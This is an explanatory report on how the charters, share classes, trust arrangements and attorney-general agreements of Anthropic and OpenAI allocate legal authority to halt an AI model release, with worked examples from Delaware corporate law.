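# Safety Authority in the Charters and Regulator Agreements of AI Companies

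## Which documents can give someone power to stop an AI release, and what would a court need from them?

Several developers of advanced AI have written safety commitments into the legal documents that create and govern them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 on conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated. xAI, which makes Grok, was once a benefit corporation but reportedly gave up that status. These arrangements matter most when some people inside or outside a company think its model is too dangerous to release. Someone then needs the authority to hold the model back, and if that person does nothing, someone else may want a court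 to step in.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages a corporation's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation assigns that role to someone else. By default, the board can therefore stop a release at its discretion, and so can the executives to whom it delegates the decision. Governance documents can change this default by giving the power to another body, limiting what directors may consider, or turning the power into an obligation.

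### Whose interests directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the interests of those whose affairs they manage, not their own. It includes loyalty, which rules out self-dealing and bad faith, and care, which requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. In a conventional company, they owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, and it can push them into decisions they dislike. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, on Gadinis's account, refusing it would have breached their duty, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

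A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The statute does not rank the three. A decision meets this duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard protects a director who delays a product for safety reasons and, most of the time, one who votes to release it. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the named benefit, and only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance the interests.

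A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public it serves, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation, records those duties. A nonprofit that controls a company usually does so as a stockholder that picks the directors, which gives it less control than it might seem. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, academics and former OpenAI staff critical of the restructuring, explained why in a letter to the two attorneys general. Directors whom a nonprofit appoints to a public benefit corporation (PBC) still owe the PBC's duties. If they put profit first in a decision, the nonprofit can dismiss them, but their successors will have the same duties in the same circumstances and may feel bound to decide the same way. The letter predates the final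 terms of the restructuring. Its argument applies where a PBC's certificate of incorporation keeps the default balancing duty, but OpenAI's certificate now departs from that default on safety and security issues.

States have their attorneys general supervise charities because beneficiaries, unlike stockholders, can seldom vote, sell or sue when they dislike what directors are doing, and often nobody could list who the beneficiaries are. A California statute on charitable trusts makes the attorney general primarily responsible for holding charities to their articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. It also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*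 (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity".

This supervision covers the nonprofit and its board, but it reaches the company underneath only as far as the nonprofit controls it. Not For Private Gain therefore raised the concern that weak control would also mean weak oversight. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court, under section 124 of the Delaware Code, to stop any corporation from transacting unauthorized business, but a PBC that strikes a poor balance between profit and purpose is not obviously doing that.

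### The documents, from the certificate down

The first document is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which founders file with the state to create the company. (The 2018 "OpenAI Charter" is a published statement of principles, not a charter in this sense.) Under section 102 of the Delaware Code, the certificate must state the company's purpose, for which "any lawful act or activity" is enough, and it may limit or regulate the directors' powers in any way that state law allows. Under section 242, amending the certificate, including its statement of purpose, requires a board resolution and approval by the holders of a majority of the voting stock. Holders of a class of stock also vote separately if the amendment would harm that class's rights. The certificate can require a larger majority for a given action, and then only that larger majority can remove the requirement.

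Anyone can get a copy of a company's certificate from the state. In October 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic amended its certificate, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) published *Anthropic's corporate structure*, which sets out who elects the director for each board seat.

Bylaws deal mostly with procedure, such as meetings, committees and officers, and may not conflict with the certificate. Stockholders can always change them, and the certificate may let the board change them too. Most certificates do, according to H2O's casebook entry *DGCL Sec. 109*. Companies do not file bylaws with the state, as the incorporation guide *Delaware Corporation Bylaws* notes, so outsiders may never see a private company's bylaws. But federal securities rules require a company making a public offering to attach its certificate and bylaws to its registration papers. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration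 Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026.

A contract can give someone power to stop a release even if the company's certificate of incorporation does not. Section 122 of the Delaware Code allows a corporation to agree with its stockholders that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of a named person or body. Such a promise is unenforceable to the extent that it contradicts the certificate. The parties write the contract and can usually amend it, and nobody else has a right to read it. OpenAI's arrangements depend heavily on such a contract. Under paragraph 9 of the California memorandum, the company and its nonprofit were to sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The attorney general gets a copy but the public does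 not, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish the relevant wording.

When the trust launched, Anthropic's outside counsel, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described three documents behind the company's structure in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*: the certificate of incorporation, the trust agreement, and a further agreement that gives the trustees access to company information. In early October 2026, loops could read only the certificate, and had to presume that the trust agreement contained some way for a large majority of stockholders to dissolve the trust.

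An agreement with an attorney general does not fit neatly into this order, because it cannot amend a certificate and its force comes from the signers' consent and the state's authority over charities. State and company lawyers negotiate the text. The California memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. It ends only if both consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Much of it consists of promises to put other documents in place, including a clause in the company's certificate and the committee's contract. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection a day later, with conditions that the Delaware Department of Justice summarized in its announcement. The memorandum and that summary are both public.

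Published policies have the least legal force and usually the most detail about models. Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out which safeguards a developer should apply to which capabilities. The company writes its own framework and can revise it or leave it unchanged without approval from stockholders or officials. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated its framework since April 2025. OpenAI had committed to adding safeguards for "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level, but had since put its Astra model in that category for cyber operations. A statute can give a policy legal force, as California's SB 53 does for a separate, narrower OpenAI document.

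### Purpose, power and duty

A document high in this order may still not oblige anyone to stop a release, depending on its wording. Some sentences state the company's purpose. Anthropic's certificate, in the version that Morley and colleagues describe, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors must weigh that purpose, but two careful directors could disagree about whether to release a given model without either being in breach.

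Paragraph 11 of the California memorandum gives the SSC the power to require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. This power is broad because the committee can use it without first making any particular finding, but the committee is also not required to act on any particular finding.

A duty, by contrast, is something a named party must do. The California memorandum also contains duties, though on other subjects. For example, the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company. If it gave only ten days' notice, the breach would be clear from the dates.

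### Five questions to put to a text

The following five questions are an aid to reading these documents. No Delaware statute or court sets them out together, and a lawyer might divide the issues differently, but a person who wanted a judge to stop a release would need an answer to every one.

1. Is there a condition whose truth someone can establish? A sum of money, a date or an evaluator's written finding will do. "Unacceptable risk" is much weaker unless the text also fixes who decides and by what measure. Courts do apply loose standards, so this is a matter of degree.
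2. Must a named party act? "The board shall" creates an obligation, where "the board may" leaves a choice.
3. Is the act specified? A judge can order a company to withhold a model. An order to "take appropriate steps" hands the decision back to the company.
4. Does someone have standing, meaning the legal right to bring this particular claim?
5. Is there a remedy, meaning something useful that the court can order?

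A document that passes the first three tests contains a trigger, which is a stated condition that, once met, obliges a named party to take a stated action. Whether anyone can enforce that obligation depends on standing (who may sue) and remedy (what a court can order).

### A worked example: two dividend clauses

Dividends are a good test case because Delaware courts have long experience with them and only money is at stake. Under section 170 of the Delaware Code, directors may pay dividends "subject to any restrictions" in the certificate of incorporation. Suppose one company's certificate reads, "The corporation shall not pay a dividend while its net assets are below $50 million," and another's reads, "The board may suspend dividends whenever it considers this prudent."

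All five questions have an answer in the first company's case. If it has assets of $180 million and liabilities of $140 million, its net assets are $40 million, because the statutory definition, as set out by ABI (the American Bankruptcy Institute), is assets minus liabilities. If the board declares a dividend, a stockholder can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which has jurisdiction to interpret and enforce certificates. The judge compares the $40 million with the clause's $50 million and has little else to decide, since the clause makes no exception for directors who had excellent reasons for paying. The court can forbid the payment. If the money has already gone out, directors who acted wilfully or negligently are personally liable to the company for the full amount under section 174 of the Delaware Code.

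Real cases are less clear, because people can value the same liability differently. If the liabilities were instead $125 million, including a pollution claim that the board values at $5 million, net assets would be $55 million and the dividend would look lawful. A stockholder who values that claim at $30 million would calculate net assets of only $30 million. The Court of Chancery considered a similar dispute, under the statute's own limits on dividends, in litigation over the chemical company Chemours. According to the law firm Morris James, the plaintiffs alleged that the directors had misjudged environmental liabilities, and the court dismissed the case. The board had relied on calculations that officers and experts had prepared under standard accounting rules, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on such material in good faith. A numerical condition therefore still leaves some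 room for judgement, but it limits the argument to one figure and how the directors arrived at it. A careful drafter would limit it further, for instance by tying the clause to the last audited balance sheet.

The second company has net assets of $40 million and falling. If its board keeps paying dividends that are lawful under the statute, and a stockholder asks the court to stop it, the clause gives the judge no threshold to apply. Its "may" imposes no obligation, and its only test is what the board considers prudent. The directors still owe fiduciary duties, and in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008, on Justia), the Delaware Supreme Court treated a spending decision within the board's discretion as subject to them. But a claim that the directors breached those duties depends on how they decided, so the stockholder loses if they were informed, free of conflicts and acting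 in good faith. A stockholder who instead complained that the board was wrong to suspend dividends would probably lose too, since stockholders have no general right to dividends, as H2O's *DGCL Sec. 170* explains.

Another weakness of the second clause is that it gives the board a power it already had, since the statute lets directors decline to pay dividends. Giving that power to an outside creditor would change much more. Similarly, a clause confirming that a company's own board may stop an AI release adds little to section 141, while a clause giving a separate body a veto creates a new check, even if nobody can force that body to use it.

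Delaware law would also permit something closer to the first clause. Under section 102(d) of the Delaware Code, most provisions of a certificate may depend on outside facts, including a determination by any person or body, if the certificate clearly and explicitly sets out how those facts operate. A certificate could therefore forbid the release of any model that a named laboratory had found, in writing, to exceed a stated score on a stated test. It could instead rely on the company's own finding, but the company could then avoid the prohibition by never making one. Choosing the measure is harder. Accountants have settled conventions for net assets, and even those left room for the Chemours dispute. Tests for dangerous capabilities are newer and change with the models, so a score that seems sensible at filing may mean little two years later, when changing it would take a board resolution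 and a stockholder vote.

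## What do Anthropic's certificate and its Long-Term Benefit Trust say about safety?

Anthropic's commitment to safety rests on one sentence in its certificate of incorporation, which states the public benefit the company exists to promote, and on the voting rights used to elect the board that must interpret that sentence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds some of these rights.

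Anthropic rearranged those voting rights when it went public. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An offering closes when the underwriters deliver the shares and the buyers pay, usually within a couple of business days of the first trade. Under Anthropic's October prospectus, the founders receive a special share immediately before closing, and a special class of stock for employees is created at closing. A certificate written for the public company has therefore very probably replaced the one Anthropic adopted earlier in the autumn.

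### The benefit clause

Anthropic's first certificate, from 2021, committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaces the last phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the two wordings using copies that Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, had obtained from Delaware. The 2026 prospectus keeps the later wording.

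The new wording makes it easier for directors to consider long-term effects. Suppose a model would speed up research for ten years but also spread knowledge that makes a deadly epidemic more likely in the following decade. Under the 2021 wording, a director could point to the obvious technological improvement, and a colleague who objected would have had to argue that a later epidemic cancels it out. The epidemic is clearly relevant under the present wording. But neither version mentions safety, catastrophic risk or holding back a model, so directors have to infer these from general language.

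Most of the board's authority over safety comes from the word "responsibly" in the certificate's public benefit purpose. The board can rely on that word to delay a release or pay for more testing. It can probably also withdraw a model that customers are already using, since "maintain" naturally covers what happens to a system after launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even where that hurts shareholder value in the near term. In the 2023 post that introduced the trust, Anthropic described the effect of the clause as "legal latitude" and gave whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of a decision it covers.

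The clause permits the board to do much more than it requires. A board would breach its balancing duty if it released a model without asking about the model's dangers, but it would have a good defence if it asked and then released the model anyway. The clause does not set a level of risk that counts as irresponsible, or define "advanced AI" or "long-term".

A director who wants to release a model can appeal to the same sentence as a director who wants to stop the release. The word "develop" implies that Anthropic builds advanced AI, and Anthropic argued in 2023 that its safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success pays for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the company's 2026 filing in his newsletter thezvi, reads it as going further. He takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and reports its claim that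 it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. A director who believes humanity is better off with Anthropic in the lead can conclude that a risky release is the responsible choice. This argument serves the company's interests, which is a reason to distrust it, but a director could believe it in good faith.

### How Anthropic measures itself against the clause

Delaware law requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it is promoting its public benefit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first in a series that the company says will be annual. It divides the clause into five goals, or "pillars", and a companion web page, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), explains them. Two of the goals directly concern safety. One is that the technical problems of AI safety "are solved", and the other is that safety becomes a universal practice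 backed by law. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and how widely people share in AI's benefits.

The explanation of the first pillar, that powerful AI "can be developed and deployed without severe, irreversible harms", is the closest thing to a definition of "responsibly". This usefully names the kind of harm that matters most, but it describes a state of the world that Anthropic hopes for. It does not commit the company to hold a model back until the world reaches that state. The second pillar depends on other developers and on legislatures, so no one could fairly blame Anthropic alone for failure on it. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, accepts this in her foreword, where she separates outcomes that Anthropic controls from those it can reach only with partners.

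The pillars can also conflict. The third includes the aim that democracies "hold the lead in AI". If Anthropic's testers wanted three more months with an unreleased model, and a Chinese developer seemed likely to match it in two, waiting would serve the first pillar but releasing the model might serve the third. Anthropic numbers the pillars but does not present them as a ranking, so the directors would have to choose, much as they would without the pillars.

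In the foreword, Amodei mostly cites benefits that have already arrived. The World Health Organization's Africa office, for instance, now uses Claude to write its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day, and security teams have directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These examples bear on whether Anthropic's models do good, and the second is also a safety benefit, but they are weak evidence on whether the company develops its models responsibly. To judge that, a reader would want to know which releases the company delayed, what its testers had found, and what the company gave up by delaying them.

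Anthropic chooses the measures and writes the assessment. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about public benefit or understand how to measure it. After the company's assessment, the report includes two pages of commentary from the trustees, who are outsiders in the sense that they neither run Anthropic nor profit from it. If they thought the company was failing its purpose, they could say so publicly there. Their main influence, though, is over who sits on the board.

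### Five classes of stock

At most companies, voting power depends on financial stake, so whoever owns half of the shares can choose the directors. Anthropic uses five classes of common stock to separate voting power from financial stake.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
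| F | The co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the total on matters put to stockholders generally | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |

(OpenAI has a Class N too, but it is unrelated and does a different job.)

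The Class F share carries 0.501/0.499 times as many votes as all the other shares voting on a question, or 50.1% of the total. If the other shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic later issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F vote rises to about 11.04 billion. Outsiders therefore cannot outvote it, however many shares they buy. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A buyers cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

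Founder LLC decides by majority how to cast this vote, so any four of the seven founders can direct it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote inside the LLC, which suggests that three would be enough if two founders left. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, whose recent offering concentrated power in Elon Musk. No founder can decide alone at Anthropic, although the seven have worked together for years and two are siblings.

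The founders describe themselves in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the company. Based on figures in Financial Express, the seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options, worth roughly $20 billion per founder at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each with about $4 billion from these shares.

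### A seven-seat board in a dispute over a release

The board has seven seats. The trust alone elects and removes three directors. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders decide who they are because they have 50.1% of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, according to Boston 25 News.

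Accounts that give the trust four of the seven directors, such as The Tech Portal's, count the seventh seat as the trust's. Anthropic also writes in its prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect the Class T directors, who form a majority. The word "generally" matters because the founders probably influence the seventh seat, which would leave the trust with three seats it can fill on its own. Under the original plan, which Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trust would eventually have chosen three of five directors.

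Oddly, the founders have a say over that seat because of the trust's majority. Nasdaq rules normally keep company executives off the body that nominates directors, but they exempt a "controlled company". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. A founder can therefore help decide who fills the seat that gives the trust its majority.

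Suppose Anthropic's testers cannot rule out that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The chief executive, using authority the board delegated to him, plans to release the model on Friday, but the trustees think this is wrong.

Trustees who object to a release can start by telling the directors. If the three directors whom the trust elects agree, they can propose that the board stop the release. If some of them disagree, the trustees can replace them, though the replacements will owe their duties to the company and may reach the same view as their predecessors. The trustees can get at most three votes this way, and a board of seven needs four to act. If the founders' three directors and the seventh director support the release, the proposal fails by three votes to four and the chief executive's decision stands. The trustees cannot remove the seventh director unless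 the nominating committee agrees. The proposal also fails if the seventh seat is empty, because the vote is tied at three all.

If the board had decided a year earlier that no frontier model could be released without its approval, the chief executive would have to win the vote, and a tie would stop the release. A procedural rule like this can matter as much as who the directors are, and the board can make or repeal one by ordinary resolution.

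The founders' power is also limited, because they cannot install a seventh director whom the trust has not nominated and so cannot secure four loyal votes by themselves. Both sides must accept the seventh director at the time of appointment, which makes an extreme choice in either direction unlikely. In a serious dispute between the trust and the founders, the outcome may therefore depend on one person whom neither can readily replace.

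### What the trust can and cannot do about safety

Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees include Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

When Anthropic created the Class T stock, it also gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Anthropic called these terms "protective provisions", a phrase that in venture capital usually refers to a right of veto, but here the trustees are only entitled to notice. This would give them time to object, or to change their directors, before something like a merger. An ordinary model release probably does not require notice, since releasing models is already Anthropic's business.

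Beyond this, the trustees' role is advisory. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic described the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders on AI's benefits and risks. The board has also consulted the trustees when approving changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. But Anthropic writes that policy and can rewrite it, and a duty to consult the trustees still leaves the decision with the board.

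None of these powers allows the trust to halt the training or release of a model. NDTV Profit concluded that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, because its authority works through the composition of the board, and the same reasoning applies to a model. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". It did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

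The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members The Standard names as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Under Delaware law, a board committee has whatever authority the board or the bylaws delegate to it, so outsiders cannot tell from this committee's name whether it can hold up a release or only report to the other directors. If its role is advisory, its members have only their two votes out of seven on the board. By contrast, the California memorandum records that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release.

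The board and the executives can stop a release whenever they choose. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reprinted his message. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as more guarded, committing Anthropic to accept outside evaluators inside the company but to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The two positions are compatible, since a company can hold back a model it distrusts without slowing down in general. But Amodei's promise is one executive's statement, and his successor could drop it without amending any governing document.

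Kreps expects the real test of such a promise to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A long delay in releasing models would leave it paying for capacity that earned less than planned. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what falls due in the first year, and the share offering has since added much more. It could probably afford to hold back one model for several months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because most of the commitments come due after the first year.

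### Does choosing directors amount to safety oversight?

Anthropic argued in 2023 that directors of an ordinary company attend to stockholders' financial interests because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. But most of the harm that AI might do would fall on people who have no contract with the company and no vote in it. PBC status permits directors to consider those people but does not make directors answerable to them. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", the trust, which has votes but no money at stake. Directors who know that the trust can end their terms should take more care over catastrophic risks, even if it never gives them an instruction. As one example, Anthropic said the trust could ensure that leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for such risks instead of racing to be first to market.

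Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, doubts how much power this gives the trustees. He told the Associated Press in the same article that they cannot determine what directors or managers do from day to day, and that if they disagree they have to go to the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority". The trustees can still influence slow-moving decisions, such as how much Anthropic spends on safety research or whom it appoints as chief executive, because directors pay close attention to ordinary stockholders, who do not run companies either. But they have little influence over a release that executives decide on within a week, because a director who defies them risks only losing her seat after the model is out.

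Mowshowitz has a different objection, which is that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The recent appointments partly support him. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Since then Anthropic has brought in Cuéllar, whose background the trust's chair described as law, governance and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who won a Nobel Prize for research on banks in financial crises. Bernanke said in Anthropic's announcement that AI's course will depend partly on the institutions that people build around it.

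One can defend these choices. If the trust acts mainly by selecting directors, it needs people who can judge directors, and a former central banker knows something about acting on uncertain evidence of a coming disaster. Anthropic also still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees. But the trustees have to know when to use their power, so at least one of them must be able to read a capability evaluation, notice what the testers left out, and tell the others when the company's reassurances are not good enough. The separate agreement that gives the trustees access to company information helps only if they know what to ask for.

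OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 bears on both criticisms. Its nonprofit board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable equity, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's clients and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

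Anthropic's trust has to work through directors, one of whom it cannot replace alone, so it is unlikely to dismiss a chief executive quickly. Investors had good reason to welcome that, but it also makes the trust unlikely to stop a dangerous release quickly. Perhaps the slower design is still better for safety, since OpenAI's directors used a much stronger power to dismiss their chief executive and could not make the dismissal last. But the episode also suggests that formal authority has little effect when staff and investors together oppose its use, and at Anthropic some of those people may be able to change the trust itself.

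### Changing or removing the trust's powers

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. In 2023 it expected the trustees to agree most changes with either the board or the other stockholders, but its "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected that experience would reduce the need for corrections while the stakes increased.

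The announcement gave no figures for these majorities, and Stein-Perlman raised this problem in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. If the people the trust is supposed to check can rewrite it, it has power only as long as they tolerate its decisions. He later got the certificate and its earlier versions from Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that the thresholds for such a vote were the only new information in them that was even moderately important.

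Morley and colleagues, in a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, defended the override as a "failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". This defense has some merit, because the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so without an override nobody could remove a group that had become foolish or corrupt. But stockholders can use an override against good trustees as easily as against bad ones. They are most likely to want it when the trust's directors are costing them a lot of money, which may be when those directors are doing their job.

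Stein-Perlman was also troubled that the trust agreement lets the company and certain long-standing stockholders enforce the trust. This looks less worrying. Anthropic set the LTBT up as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no individual beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who breaks its terms, so in a purpose trust someone else must have that right for the terms to be binding. A right to enforce the terms is also narrower than a right to change them, and it should matter only if the trustees break the rules.

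It is unclear how an override would work in practice. The trust is the only holder of Class T, so under Delaware's default rule of a separate class vote, it could veto an amendment that stripped the class of its powers. Its directors might also block the board resolution that any amendment needs. An override presumably works some other way. For instance, the trust agreement might require the trustees to give up their share once enough stockholders have voted for the override.

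The public offering changed who has enough votes to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can now do so if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. Large outside investors such as Amazon and Google have less influence. Each owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, but both receive non-voting Class N stock.

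This is probably safer than a structure in which big investors could tip the vote, because the founders and employees chose to work at a company with this mission, and those with the most Class E votes have promised to give the most away. But they also build the models. If the trust tried to stop a release that nearly everyone at Anthropic had spent a year preparing, it would be questioning the judgement of the same people who could overrule it. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023. Pledging shares to charity reduces the financial motive to do the same but doesn't remove it, since the charities gain when the share price rises.

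The founders' control ends once most of them have left. The Class F share then ends, and the Class E shares expire with it. The board then divides into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he expects this to happen well after the "singularity", when, on his reading, Anthropic expects AI progress to move far beyond human control of its pace. If he is right about the timing, the trust will have the most power after Anthropic has made its most dangerous decisions.

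Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone other than the trust will hold the Class T share, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing. Directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", even if the new holder had no commitment to that purpose. The benefit clause and the duty to balance it against profit would remain in force. But the new holder could use the share to choose its own directors, who would decide what "responsibly" requires.

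## What does OpenAI's 2025 certificate require of its directors on safety?

OpenAI's certificate bars its directors from considering what stockholders stand to gain or lose when they decide a safety or security issue. Anthropic's certificate allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses OpenAI's directors. This power and the safety rule both remain from a stronger system of nonprofit control, which OpenAI proposed to abolish in 2024.

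### The restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. According to Lawfare, by 2019 its leaders thought that a nonprofit could not raise the money its mission required, so they created a commercial subsidiary. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly, under an operating agreement that put the mission above profit in all decisions. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI also reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit to govern. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

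In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new PBC run the whole business. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder with a staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares this proposal with the arrangements before and after it, and finds that the proposal would have left the nonprofit with no control over the business.

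On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC after all. It still had to persuade the attorneys general. Ten days later, it told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. That same month, Not For Private Gain objected that nonprofit control would not be enough unless the certificate also changed the directors' default duties.

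The final certificate makes that change for part of the company's business. Delaware approved it on 28 October 2025 (Donovan, *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*), creating OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft has 27%, and employees and other investors have the rest. These percentages measure ownership, and the Foundation's power to choose directors comes from a separate class of stock, although Fortune (2026) describes the Foundation as having given up 74% of its control. The Foundation did give up its claim on profits above the old ceiling and its reserved authority over AGI, which the company may now sell like any other product.

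### The benefit clause

Article III of the certificate states the company's public benefit. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's, which is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, host Rob Wiblin read more of the nonprofit's purpose clause from its 2020 certificate. The clause also names AI research as one means to this end and says the nonprofit may support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology.

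Under the nonprofit's clause, safety is something the nonprofit may support, while the mission itself is an outcome, benefit to humanity. Any director can infer that a catastrophe would not benefit humanity. The mission is much less useful for deciding what to do about a model that would probably speed up medical research but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone cause an epidemic.

Fortune reports that the nonprofit reworded the mission statement in its tax returns six times in nine filings, and that the latest version no longer mentions safety. The change may show how OpenAI wants to describe itself, but it has little legal effect on directors' duties because the certificate, not the tax return, defines the mission.

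### What the mission-only clause takes off the table

The mission-only clause is in the second paragraph of Article III. As the California memorandum describes it, on safety and security issues the board must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...".

Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes helps users break into computer networks. Fixing this would take three months and cost $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could decide, after an honest discussion, that the sales matter more than a modest risk.

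OpenAI's directors have to leave the stockholders' $2 billion out of the decision. The words "any other interest" also exclude the interests of employees whose bonuses depend on the launch and customers who have planned around it. The people whose networks might suffer still count because they are part of humanity, but the directors consider them through the mission rather than as a separate group. The directors then have to decide whether releasing the model now or in three months would do more to make AGI benefit everyone.

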